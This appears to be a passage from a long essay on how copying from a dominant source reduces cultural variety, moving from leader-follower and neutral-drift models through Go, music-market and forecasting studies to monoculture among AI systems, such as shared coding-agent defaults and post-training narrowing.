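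A leader can also take its actions from the followers. If the model picks a random follower as the leader in each step, as Gabora's program did in the published run, the effective number for b = 0.1 is about 6.2. That is well below 12 but far above the 2.2 for a fixed leader, because no action has a permanent source. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) made a similar comparison in a model of authors who write with AI. The AI was either fixed and shared, shared but able to learn from the authors' texts, or adapted to each author. Shared AI models could drive diversity to low levels, while personal adaptation and authors' own preferences could preserve it.

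Turnover measures change over time by counting the new entries in a list of the most common items. In *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026) found that turnover among the most common words in scientific abstracts rose sharply after 2023, when the use of language models became widespread, but vocabulary did not shrink. A fast-changing leader could produce this pattern, but so could a burst of new research topics, and the timing alone is not enough to distinguish them.

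### One-to-many transmission

The leader in this model is an extreme case of one-to-many transmission, in which many people learn something from the same person. In *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman built a mathematical theory of how culture passes between people, including a comparison of learning from parents with learning from teachers. They borrowed the idea of drift from population genetics. Drift is a change in how common something is that happens by chance alone, as when the only two people who know a song happen to have no pupils.

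The strength of drift depends on the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population with equally strong drift. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) gives the example of a population of 500 and another of 1,000. The larger population shrank to ten people ten generations ago and then recovered, so its effective size is only about 92. If one in ten acts of learning produces something new, the expected number of variants is 223 in the population of 500 and 41 in the population of 1,000.

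Deffner and colleagues also showed that if only R people, picked at random in each generation, can pass on what they do, the effective size is R, however many people learn from them. With a single teacher, it is 1. The effect is weaker in the model above because followers also learn from each other. With one fixed leader and b = 0.1, 100 followers are about as varied as 11 followers without a leader.

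Networks with a few highly connected people have the same problem to a lesser degree. In simulations by Deffner and colleagues, such networks lowered the effective size and cultural diversity, while networks of tight local clusters tended to raise both. Random connections made no difference, whether few or many. Unequal influence reduces variety here, and the number of connections matters much less.

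*Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models* (Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman, 2011) describes a model in which one teacher serves for life. Every newcomer copies the teacher, and when the teacher dies, a random survivor takes over. The effective population size is about 2.26, whatever the actual size. The people in this model have much in common unless they copy inaccurately.

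Aoki and colleagues found that one-to-many transmission makes individual cultural changes faster, but not more frequent unless the teacher is unusually inventive. This only partly supports the view, common among researchers, that such transmission is a fast route to cultural change. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* (2026), for example, attributes rapid change to successive influential figures. In a population of 25, a teacher's innovation has a 52 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, and if it does, this takes about four generations, compared with 24 when people copy each other at random. An innovation by anyone else has only a 2 per cent chance, half of what it would have without a teacher. If everyone innovates once per generation, the expected number of innovations that eventually take over is 1 × 0.52 + 24 × 0.02 = 1 per generation,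 the same as without a teacher. If the teacher innovates twice as often as the others, the number rises to 1.52.

### Low variety as evidence of selection

In neutral models, people copy without regard to quality. *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape* describes how the archaeologist Fraser Neiman applied a result from genetics to culture: the diversity that a neutral population settles at depends on θ = 2Nₑμ, where Nₑ is the effective population size. For 100 people and μ = 0.05, θ is 10. The effective number of actions is roughly 1 + θ, or 11, close to the 11.8 calculated above.

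Neiman used such a prediction to study decorations on pottery from southern Illinois. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* explains that this method compares the diversity of the artefacts with a neutral model's prediction. A match suggests that the diversity is mostly due to chance, while a mismatch points to selection, meaning that people preferred some designs to others.

This test can be misleading when there is a leader. Suppose a researcher studies 100 potters and knows that μ is 0.05. The neutral model predicts variety equivalent to about 12 equally common designs, but the pots show the equivalent of 2.2. The researcher may conclude that the most common design was better or more attractive, although the potters could have copied one prominent workshop without comparing designs. Similarly, if AI systems all use one method, its popularity is weak evidence that the method is good.

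The difference between neutral copying and choosing by quality is one of degree. Bentley and colleagues describe a general model in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to

p^J · e^(βU),

where p is the option's current popularity and U its quality. J measures how strongly people follow popularity and β how clearly they can see quality. With J = 1 and β = 0, people copy in proportion to popularity and the model is neutral. EVOC's agents, which know every score exactly, are at the opposite extreme as far as quality is concerned.

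Even when quality affects which variants last, learning from a teacher can make better variants much less likely to take over and worse ones slightly more likely. *The Rate of Cultural Change in One-to-Many Social Transmission* (Seki and Ihara, 2012) models a population of 25 in which people keep some variants longer than others. When new variants were on average easier to keep than old ones, an innovation took over with probability 0.225 if people learned from one another and 0.057 if they learned from a teacher. When new variants were on average harder to keep, the probabilities were 0.024 and 0.029. A useful innovation by an ordinary member spreads only once someone who has it becomes the teacher, whereas everyone learns the teacher's innovation, even an inconvenient one.

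### Better actions and arbitrary losses

If followers copy only what scores higher, some loss of variety is progress. A population that drops 30 poor ways of making a tool and keeps eight good ones has lost nothing useful. If it then drops seven of those eight, which all work equally well, the loss is arbitrary, because it brings no improvement and a different seven could just as easily have disappeared.

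When the best actions are known, one can separate the variety lost through improvement from the variety lost arbitrarily. Suppose exactly eight actions tie for the top score, and the effective number of actions in a population falls from 40 to 2. If each agent had independently found one of the eight, with equal probability, the effective number would have ended near 8. Improvement alone would therefore be expected to reduce it from 40 to 8, a factor of five. The further fall from 8 to 2, a factor of four, is arbitrary. The followers in Leijnen and Gabora's study all ended up with the same one of eight top-scoring actions, an arbitrary loss of a factor of eight.

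Gabora describes arbitrary loss in EVOC as drift, using the example of waving, which one can do with either hand. The neutral model only approximates this, because such losses stop in EVOC once every agent has a top-scoring action. In the neutral model, followers keep copying forever, and a leader can draw them away from an action at any time.

Groups of people also lose equally good alternatives. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), participants guessed numbers, received scores and could see their neighbours' guesses and scores. Without anyone broadcasting a solution, members of a group tended to converge on similar ones, even when another was just as good.

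### The dispute over well-connected groups

Losing variety early can also prevent a group from finding the best solution. Researchers often picture a hard problem as a landscape in which height stands for quality. Someone who takes only upward steps can get stuck on top of a low hill, because every small step from there leads down and the highest peak is out of sight. A group that keeps people on several hills is more likely to reach the highest peak.

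David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated such searches in 2007 and found that well-connected groups did worse in the long run, because good solutions spread so fast that everyone settled on the same one too early. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) found the opposite in 256 web experiments, in which groups of 16 people searched for the solution to a complex problem. Groups with faster communication did better, even though the problem had properties that should have favoured slower communication.

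In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) reproduced both results by changing how agents choose what to copy. Their 100 agents looked at a few others' solutions and picked either the best or the most common one. They adopted it only if it was better than their own solution, and otherwise tried a small change to their own. Sparse networks performed better when agents picked the best solution, and well-connected networks performed better when agents picked the most common one.

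This happens because the most common solution in a small sample is often no better than the one an agent already has. Agents who look for the most common solution therefore experiment more, and the group keeps several solutions in use for longer. Fast communication then helps because it spreads good solutions without stopping the search. Agents who look for the best solution find an improvement almost immediately and stop experimenting too soon. They settled on a single, mediocre solution to complex problems but did very well on problems with only one peak, where there was no lower peak to get stuck on.

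Barkoczi and Galesic inferred the rule that people in Mason and Watts's experiments had followed from the finding that participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution when two or three of their neighbours had it. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) gives the explanation some support. It reports 16 competitions in which data scientists adopted only solutions better than their own. The groups with less efficient networks did better in all 16, as Lazer and Friedman would have predicted.

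Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, offer another explanation. They simulate 16 agents with different skills, each able to see some solutions that the others miss. An agent can copy the best solution among its neighbours, or collaborate by asking them what they would try in its position. A line, in which each agent knew only its immediate neighbours, did better than a network in which everyone knew everyone when agents only copied, but worse when they only collaborated. This explanation is convincing for teams that pool expertise, but it seems to fit Mason and Watts's experiments less well, since people in them mainly saw each other's results.

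A leader visible to every agent creates a shortcut across the whole network, so it should do the most harm where agents copy the best visible solution to a problem with many local optima. EVOC's agents copy in nearly this way, but its problems are too easy for the harm to show. Akçakır and colleagues also found that copying raised the average quality of the group's solutions but lowered the quality of the best one to below what the same agents found when they worked alone. This could hurt a research team, which may need only one member to succeed, but help a company that needs nearly all of its thousand customer-service agents to do well.

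## How people copy prominent people and machines

In the simulations above, agents copy by a fixed rule that the researcher chose. People, however, differ in whom they copy, rarely see everything the other person does, and often change what they have learned. Human copying therefore reduces variety more in some circumstances than in others, and some kinds of copying preserve it.

### Whom people copy

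Selective social learning means copying some people or actions in preference to others. People may prefer to copy those who get good results, those who have prestige, or the majority. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson set out much of the theory in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985).

Copying successful people reduces variety in much the same way as EVOC's rule of copying only better actions. Unlike in EVOC, though, people often can't tell which of a successful person's habits led to the success.

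Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White (2001) explained prestige as deference that people freely give to someone they want to learn from. Newcomers can then use this deference as a clue to who is skilled, instead of judging skill themselves. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, gives an example from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, one reply to a common opening became increasingly popular among professionals and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called it a poor move, and it soon vanished from professional play. He may well have been right, but professionals apparently dropped the move because of his verdict, not its results. People could drop a good option in the same way if a prestigious person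 misjudged it.

Conformity, in the strict sense, means adopting the most common action more often than its share of the population would suggest. Suppose each learner chooses between two actions by looking at three random people and doing what most of them do. If 60 per cent of a large group start with the first action, 65 per cent will have it after one round and 97 per cent after five. If each learner copied just one random person, the expected share would stay at 60 per cent. In a neighbouring group where the same action starts at 40 per cent, conformity reduces it to 3 per cent after five rounds. So conformity reduces variety within each group but increases the difference between groups. It can maintain such differences even when people move and marry between groups, as Derex and Boyd (2016) note in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. But this depends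 on people conforming to their own group. Conformity would no longer maintain the differences if everyone followed the same majority.

Other features of human learning mostly add variety. People who see different examples copy different things. They also make mistakes, reinterpret what they saw and keep inventing. In the calculation of the leader's effect, a copying error that produces a new action counts towards μ, as an invention does, although most errors probably make a skill worse.

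### A music market with eight histories

A song is released into the market only once, so nobody can tell whether a hit would still have been a hit if the first few listeners had chosen differently. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem by running the same market several times. In two web experiments, 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

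In each experiment, a fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Each of the others entered one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in random order. The second showed them in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded songs came first.

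In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and they were more unequal in the second experiment than in the first. Salganik and colleagues mainly measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs are equally popular and approaches 1 when one song gets all the downloads. They found the same pattern with the Herfindahl index, so the effective number of songs also fell.

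The winners were also hard to predict. A song's share of downloads varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

So each world lost variety, but different worlds favoured different songs. Someone who visited all eight would have found more variety than someone who stayed in one. If all the participants had seen the same download counts, there would have been only one set of hits, and chance would have determined much of it.

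The second experiment probably overstates the effect of other people's choices. Half of the participants listened to at most one song, so being at the top of the list must have been an advantage in itself. The two experiments also drew on different audiences, with 36 per cent women in the first and 74 per cent in the second. However, Salganik and Watts (2009) obtained similar results from 2,930 participants with quite different backgrounds and tastes. People in these markets saw totals rather than the choice of a prominent person, so the experiments are evidence about popularity, not prestige.

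### Partly separated groups

Derex and Boyd tested whether a group that keeps its variety can use it later. They asked 144 students in Montpellier to work in groups of six to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Each player had 72 attempts and combined three ingredients at a time. The six initial ingredients allowed 56 combinations, two of which unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1. A1 led to A2 and then A3, while B1 led separately to B2 and then B3. Players needed both A3 and B3 to go further.

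In half of the 24 groups, every player saw the results of all five others after each attempt. Each of the other groups was split into three pairs. For the first 36 attempts, players in these groups saw only their partner's results. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three attempts.

| | Found A3 | Found B3 | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected groups | 50% | 33.3% | 0% |
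| Partly connected groups | 91.7% | 66.7% | 58.3% |

There were only 12 groups of each kind, so the percentages are imprecise, but a difference of seven groups to none is unlikely to be chance. All seven went on to combine the two ingredients. The fully connected groups scored higher at first but then stopped improving, and on average they produced their best remedy after only 35 attempts. Once someone had made progress on one path, the others copied it, and starting again on the other path would have lowered their scores for a while.

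Separating the pairs did not guarantee that they would take different paths. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had taken the same path. One would expect about that many by chance, because three pairs choosing at random between two paths will all choose the same one a quarter of the time, or in three of 12 groups. In the other two failed groups, at least one pair had started on a different path but abandoned it after seeing a better remedy elsewhere.

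Mason and Watts found that faster communication helped groups with a complex problem. Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the task. Mason and Watts's participants searched a map where they could jump between any two points, so a group that had settled on a mediocre solution could still find a better one by chance. In the remedy task, participants had to work through both paths before they could reach the best combinations. Much of technology is similar, since inventions build on earlier ones.

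The experiment also made copying easy, because players could look up exactly how others had made an ingredient. Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups lose skills that are hard to pass on, so Derex and Boyd expect some intermediate level of contact to be best. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) later reached the same conclusion about cultural accumulation.

### A strategy learned from machines

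In these studies, people learned only from people. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when some of the teachers are machines. Their 30 populations each had five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. The other 1,155 players across all 30 populations were people.

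Players made ten moves through a network, and each link they followed added or subtracted points. Someone who always took the largest immediate gain could earn at most 2,000 points, from ten links worth 200 each. A better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 to reach links worth 400, for up to 2,650 points. The machines, small neural networks that learned by trial and error, found this strategy after about five minutes of training, but none of the 195 people in the first generations did.

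Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one as a teacher and watched that player solve four networks. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which. No participant saw the same network twice, so learners had to work out the teacher's strategy instead of memorising the moves.

In the first generation that could copy, 90 per cent chose a machine as their teacher. By the last generation, every player in the mixed populations could be traced back to a machine through a chain of chosen teachers. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because if 90 per cent of eight learners choose a machine, on average fewer than one learner per population has a human teacher, and that line of descent ends as soon as nobody picks its members.

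Common descent also didn't make everyone act alike. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people used the machines' strategy in every generation. In the other six, the strategy had died out by the last generation, even though all the players still descended from a machine. Brinkmann and colleagues also compared people's moves with those the machine would have made in the same position. They estimated that the odds of a match were about 3.2 times as high in mixed populations as in all-human ones in the first generation of learners, but only 1.9 times as high three generations later.

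The researchers did not measure the variety of strategies, but players' written descriptions give a rough idea of it. After watching a teacher, 39.8 per cent of learners in the mixed populations mentioned accepting losses on purpose, compared with 1.9 per cent in the all-human populations. Sorting the descriptions only by whether they mention this strategy gives an effective number of strategies of about 1.9 in the mixed populations and 1.04 in the others. By this crude measure the machines increased variety, although the number of original sources fell sharply. Variety rose because the machines introduced a strategy that people almost never discovered and many learners did not pick up. It would have fallen again if everyone had adopted that strategy.

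The machines' influence depended on people's ability to recognise successful teachers. In a simulation of the experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues found that machines helped a population adopt a hard-to-find strategy when agents chose the teacher with the highest score, but not when they chose at random. The strategy also had to be hard to find but possible to learn. In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help, while long and exact sequences of moves were too hard for them to learn and pass on.

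### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go offers a test outside the laboratory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Players could soon train with programs stronger than any human. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

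For each move, Shin and colleagues used a program called KataGo to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with KataGo's choice. By this measure, the quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then improved markedly. To measure novelty, they found the move at which each game's sequence of moves first differed from every earlier game in the database. This move came earlier in the game after the programs appeared.

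New moves also became better. Before 2016, a move that departed from all earlier games was on average about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.09 points.

Several checks suggest that players did not produce this pattern only by memorising the programs' moves. The quality and novelty of moves rose even among those that differed from KataGo's choice. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, when almost every game has reached a position no one has seen before, and for replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. Human play after 2016 still looked novel when Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record.

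However, professionals' games can become more novel while also becoming more alike. If all professionals switched from a well-explored opening to a little-explored one, their games would differ from every earlier recorded game after fewer moves, because fewer earlier games used that opening.

Beheim measured variety directly in the first two moves of 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, using an effective number that gives rare openings more weight than 1/Σp² does. Variety rose in the 1970s and early 1980s, then declined to its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory. It recovered moderately when the strong programs arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its earlier level. During the long decline, who played whom also changed, from many small groups of players to a few large ones, roughly as Derex and Boyd's experiment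 would predict. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review of such studies, therefore argues that anyone who attributes convergence to AI has to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the channels through which it reached people.

The two findings are compatible, because players may begin with a few standard openings and still leave known sequences earlier than they used to. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) found signs of convergence in a different feature of the game. It measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another, and found that professionals after 2016 kept more of these dependencies open, as strong programs do. The increase began around 2008, when programs were much weaker, so AlphaGo cannot be the only cause.

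According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals now train by reproducing moves that programs suggest, and the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the program's choice more than 37 per cent of the time. This widely quoted figure is not in itself evidence of copying, because about 40 per cent of all the moves in Shin and colleagues' data matched those of the Go program KataGo, and most of that data's time span was before AlphaGo. The two figures may, however, cover different stages of the game.

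The evidence for convergence is clearer in online chess. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) grouped players by how much AI feedback they had received on past games. The more feedback a group had received, the less varied its openings were, with a correlation of −0.59. Players who seek a lot of feedback probably also play and study more, which might narrow their choice of openings anyway.

### Forecasters and the errors of AI models

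Some loss of variety may be worthwhile when a good strategy spreads, but not when an error does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined whether AI models' errors had spread to people on Metaculus, a website where users estimate the probability of future events.

Spiro first gave 568 questions with known answers to three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for M given earlier, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. But the correlation overstates how much the models have in common, because Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 or 0) from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors. All three models also overestimated the chance that events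 would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

Spiro then compared the Metaculus community's forecasts from before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, with those from February 2023 onwards, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' answers, but they had also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for this Spiro found no clear effect of the models. Spiro estimated that a gap of 10 percentage points between the community and the models moved the community's forecasts by 0.23 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.73.

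This is weak evidence that people resisted the models' errors. Spiro calculates that the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and that a reliable result would require about 500 questions. The comparison also began about two months after ChatGPT's release, when the three models Spiro tested did not yet exist. Forecasters could have copied an earlier model with different errors.

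The forecasters also had little reason to copy the models, because the community's forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. Brinkmann and colleagues' participants, by contrast, could see that the machines scored higher. Both results are consistent with people copying selectively. However, the forecasters were unusually skilled, and people who cannot judge a model's accuracy may be more willing to adopt its errors.

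Spiro's last comparison suggests that the influence may have run from people to models. Before ChatGPT, people tended to overestimate the same kinds of events that the models later overestimated, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but with only five topics, chance could easily have produced the change. The models probably learned some of their biases from human writing, so a person and a model can share an error even if the person has never used the model.

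### What a human copier can do

A person who learns from someone else can do several things that an AI system may not do when it takes on a leading model's habits:

- People can judge the source and ignore it if their own method works better. Training on another model's outputs has no such step unless the developers add one.
- People can select, for example by adopting a program's opening while keeping their own style for the rest of the game. A system that runs another company's model gets all of its habits at once.
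- People misremember and misunderstand, which costs them some useful skills but also produces new variants. Copying a model's weights introduces no such errors.
- People go on inventing after they have copied, and may improve on what they learned or abandon it. A model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again, although an AI agent can still try new actions while it works.

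## Many systems running the same model

A chatbot that runs another company's model sends every request to a running copy of the same weights, so from the first day it does whatever the model does. This is duplication rather than imitation, which requires a learner who already has habits and takes over someone else's. The chatbot has no answers of its own to replace, and it never observes the model or decides whether to adopt its answers.

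A population in EVOC loses actions it once had, but a group of copies never had the variety it lacks. That missing variety is visible only in a comparison with what the companies would otherwise have used, such as their own staff or a mixture of models.

### One rule, many situations

Copies of a model share a rule for choosing actions but can still act differently. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithmic player as a function that takes an input and returns a probability for each possible action. An AI agent's input includes the company's instructions, the conversation so far, the results of any tools and whatever the software has stored in memory. Two copies can therefore act differently because they receive different inputs, or because they randomly draw different actions from the same probabilities.

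Suppose two online shops run chatbots on the same model, and a customer of each reports a broken jug worth €30. The first shop's instructions allow refunds of up to €50, while the second's require a manager to approve every refund. The first chatbot refunds the money, and the second passes the case to a human. Both apply the same rule, which is to follow the shop's instructions, but an observer would see two different actions.

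Suppose a bakery and a dentist each ask a coding agent that runs this model to build a booking website. Several payment services would work, and neither business specifies one. If the model picks one service with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the two sites will use the same service with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The businesses have no shared need that would explain a match, and neither agent sees the other's work. The sites tend to match because the prompts leave the choice to the model, which usually picks the same service.

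In general, if the model chooses action i with probability pᵢ in one deployment and qᵢ in another, the two choose the same action with probability Σpᵢqᵢ. With identical inputs, this probability is Σpᵢ², so the effective number of actions in a large group of copies is 1/Σpᵢ². In the payment example, that number is about 1.2 for a hundred copies or a million.

### What coding agents choose by default

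Amplifying, a company whose reports are aimed at sellers of software tools, measured such defaults in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It prepared four software projects and wrote 270 open-ended requests for them, without naming any product. Each of three versions of Claude answered every request three times, and 2,073 of the 2,430 responses contained a recognisable choice. Claude Code chose GitHub Actions for automatic testing and release in 94 per cent of cases, Stripe for payments in 91 per cent and shadcn/ui, a set of ready-made interface components, in 90 per cent. A 91 per cent share again gives an effective number of about 1.2.

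Other categories were less uniform. Amplifying counted 252 cases in which Claude Code wrote its own code instead of recommending a product, more than it counted for any single tool. The study had no comparison group of human programmers, many of whom also use Stripe and GitHub Actions. It therefore measures how consistent the defaults are, but not how much variety they remove.

A model's default choices probably matter most when someone starts a new project and has few preferences. An existing project limits them more. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined changes that coding agents proposed to real software. The agents used a broad range of libraries (packages of ready-made code). Their choices varied with the programming language, with data-analysis packages in Python and cloud tools in Go. When they added a library that the project did not yet have,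 it was mostly for testing or development.

A user may also not notice that there was a choice. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) points out that coding agents add libraries as part of a larger plan, without asking for approval of each one. Teams can set limits in a configuration file beforehand, but only on choices they have thought of.

Following the default can be sensible for a programmer who relies on the model, because the model may write better code with that library. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) tested six models on 170 libraries and found that a model may write good code with one library and poor code with another of similar purpose and popularity. According to the paper, libraries that models handle badly are likely to lose users gradually. A default that began as an accident of the training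 data could therefore become the better option.

### Choosing a model

Buyers judge AI models and choose between them, which adds a selection step that copying alone lacks. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) describes payment data from Ramp, a corporate card company, which show American firms switching readily between AI providers for reasons that include performance, price and restrictions on data.

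However, buyers can select only whole models. A company that picks a model for its programming skill also gets the model's habit of choosing a particular payment service, much as EVOC's toolmakers copy useless arm positions along with useful leg positions. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a gene with no effect of its own spreads because it lies next to a useful one. A habit can become widespread this way without anyone comparing it with an alternative.

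Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who imitate each other's choice of model. Each user has one of three small commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an instruction to act either selfishly or for the collective good. The model writes a strategy for a game and turns it into a program, which then plays for the user. After each round of games, every user looks at one random other user and copies that user's model and instruction with probability

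1/(1 + e^(−(π′ − π))),

where π′ is the other user's score and π the user's own, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Users do not see each other's programs. Someone who switches receives a new program, drawn from 512 that the chosen model wrote under the chosen instruction. Occasionally a user also changes model or instruction at random.

The researchers used three games. In the public goods game, the program doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players, including those who gave nothing. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the players contribute. In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much. The table gives averages from the end of 100 runs. Efficiency is the players' total score on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0) to the best (100 per cent).

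| Game | Players per game | Most common model | Selfish instruction | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Gemini, 44% | 60% | 65% |
| Collective risk | 4 | GPT, 47% | 82% | 57% |
| Common resource | 4 | Gemini, 84% | 44% | 91% |
| Public goods | 64 | GPT, 73% | 89% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 64 | GPT, 87% | 91% | 23% |
| Common resource | 64 | Claude, 47% | 81% | 15% |

Which model became most common depended on the game and the group size, so none of the three was best in general. Imitation did not always lead to a monoculture, since in half of the cases the leading model had fewer than half of the users. Outcomes were worst in large groups, where selfish instructions spread because one player's restraint makes little difference to the total.

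Selection in this simulation was weak. A user copied an equally successful user half the time, and even the largest possible gap in scores raised the probability only to 73 per cent. Willis and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to this setting, though larger groups remained riskier. They also left out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and assumed that users can see how well others are doing. A real company rarely knows how its competitor's AI agents perform, and may rely on published test scores or reputation instead.

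### How dominant any one model is

Several companies compete for the lead in late 2026. Menlo Ventures (2026), an investor in Anthropic, estimated in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* what companies spend on APIs, which their software uses to send requests to a model. Anthropic's share of this spending rose from 40 to 55 per cent in a year and OpenAI's from 27 to 31 per cent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 per cent. The effective number of providers fell from about 3.5 to about 2.4.

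Payment records show the two leaders closer together, at least by number of customers. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reported that 44.8 per cent of American businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic in October, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 6.3 per cent paid SpaceXAI. Only 56.8 per cent paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 per cent, or about half of those paying for AI, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Many companies therefore run more than one model.

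The leading providers' share of spending probably overstates their share of usage, because cheaper models do more work for the same money. Open models account for 4 per cent of spending but 19 per cent of usage, according to Menlo Ventures. Even so, the corporate market looks far more concentrated than OpenRouter, where the effective number of providers was about 8.7.

By some counts, ChatGPT is well ahead of other chatbots among consumers. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers website and app visits to six chatbots in September. No rival had 10 per cent, and the effective number of chatbots was about 1.5. Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reported a much lower share in June, and Constantin's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (2026) described a fragmenting market. These accounts may differ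 because they count different things. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once adds one user to each, but ten sessions to ChatGPT and one to Gemini.

All these figures describe companies or products, and each company offers several models at once, so any single set of weights has a smaller share than its provider. Kharazian reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra together took 69.5 per cent of spending in October. A few models from two companies probably do much of the work that businesses pay for, but each has competitors, unlike EVOC's single leader.

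### When many systems change version

A provider can replace a model for many customers at the same time. Some customers receive the new version automatically, while others keep the old one for as long as the provider offers it. A system that changes version gets all of the new model's behaviors at once, including any that suit it less well than the old ones.

In Amplifying's study of Claude Code, the three model versions had the same top choice in 18 of 20 categories when the type of project was the same, so most defaults survived an update. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the test with Fable, a later Claude model. The share of custom code rose to 21.4 per cent, from 11 per cent two generations earlier, and GitHub Actions and Stripe accounted for all choices in their categories. Opus 4.8, another recent Claude model, wrote custom code in 20.5 per cent of cases, so customers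 who picked it instead of Fable got nearly the same increase in custom code.

Such a change does not necessarily reduce variety at any one moment, and more custom code may even increase it, since each project gets its own version. The favourites in 13 of 20 categories also depended on the project's programming language and framework, as expected of a rule that responds to its input. But the change affects many projects at once. If half of all coding agents run one model and an update changes a tenth of its open choices, 5 per cent of all such choices shift, even though users' needs have not changed.

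### How later training narrows a model's answers

The probabilities in a model's rule depend heavily on how its developers trained it. A base model has learned only to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then post-train it, usually on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and avoid harmful replies, but it also tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers. Researchers call it generative monoculture when a model's output is much less varied than its training data.

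Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, compared base and post-trained versions of eight families of open models. They asked the models, in 64 wordings, for the best or most promising solution to climate change, and sampled 50 answers to each wording at a temperature of 1. Another model extracted the key terms from the answers, and the researchers sorted these into 48 topics. The terms were most varied in the base models, less varied in post-trained models of about the same size, and least varied in larger post-trained models.

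Renewable energy was among the topics that gained most. The odds that a large post-trained model mentioned it were about 45 times those for a small base model. The paper calls this 45 times more likely, but odds differ from probabilities. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10 per cent of its answers, odds 45 times as high would mean 83 per cent, about eight times as often. Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy all became less common. Some commercial models mentioned nuclear energy much more often than the open models did, so post-training does not always lead models to omit it.

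The answers in the same comparison on poverty and homelessness were also narrower. The average distance between key terms, a measure of how much their meanings differ, fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Universal basic income and retraining appeared in them more often, and reforms affecting landlords and pensions less often.
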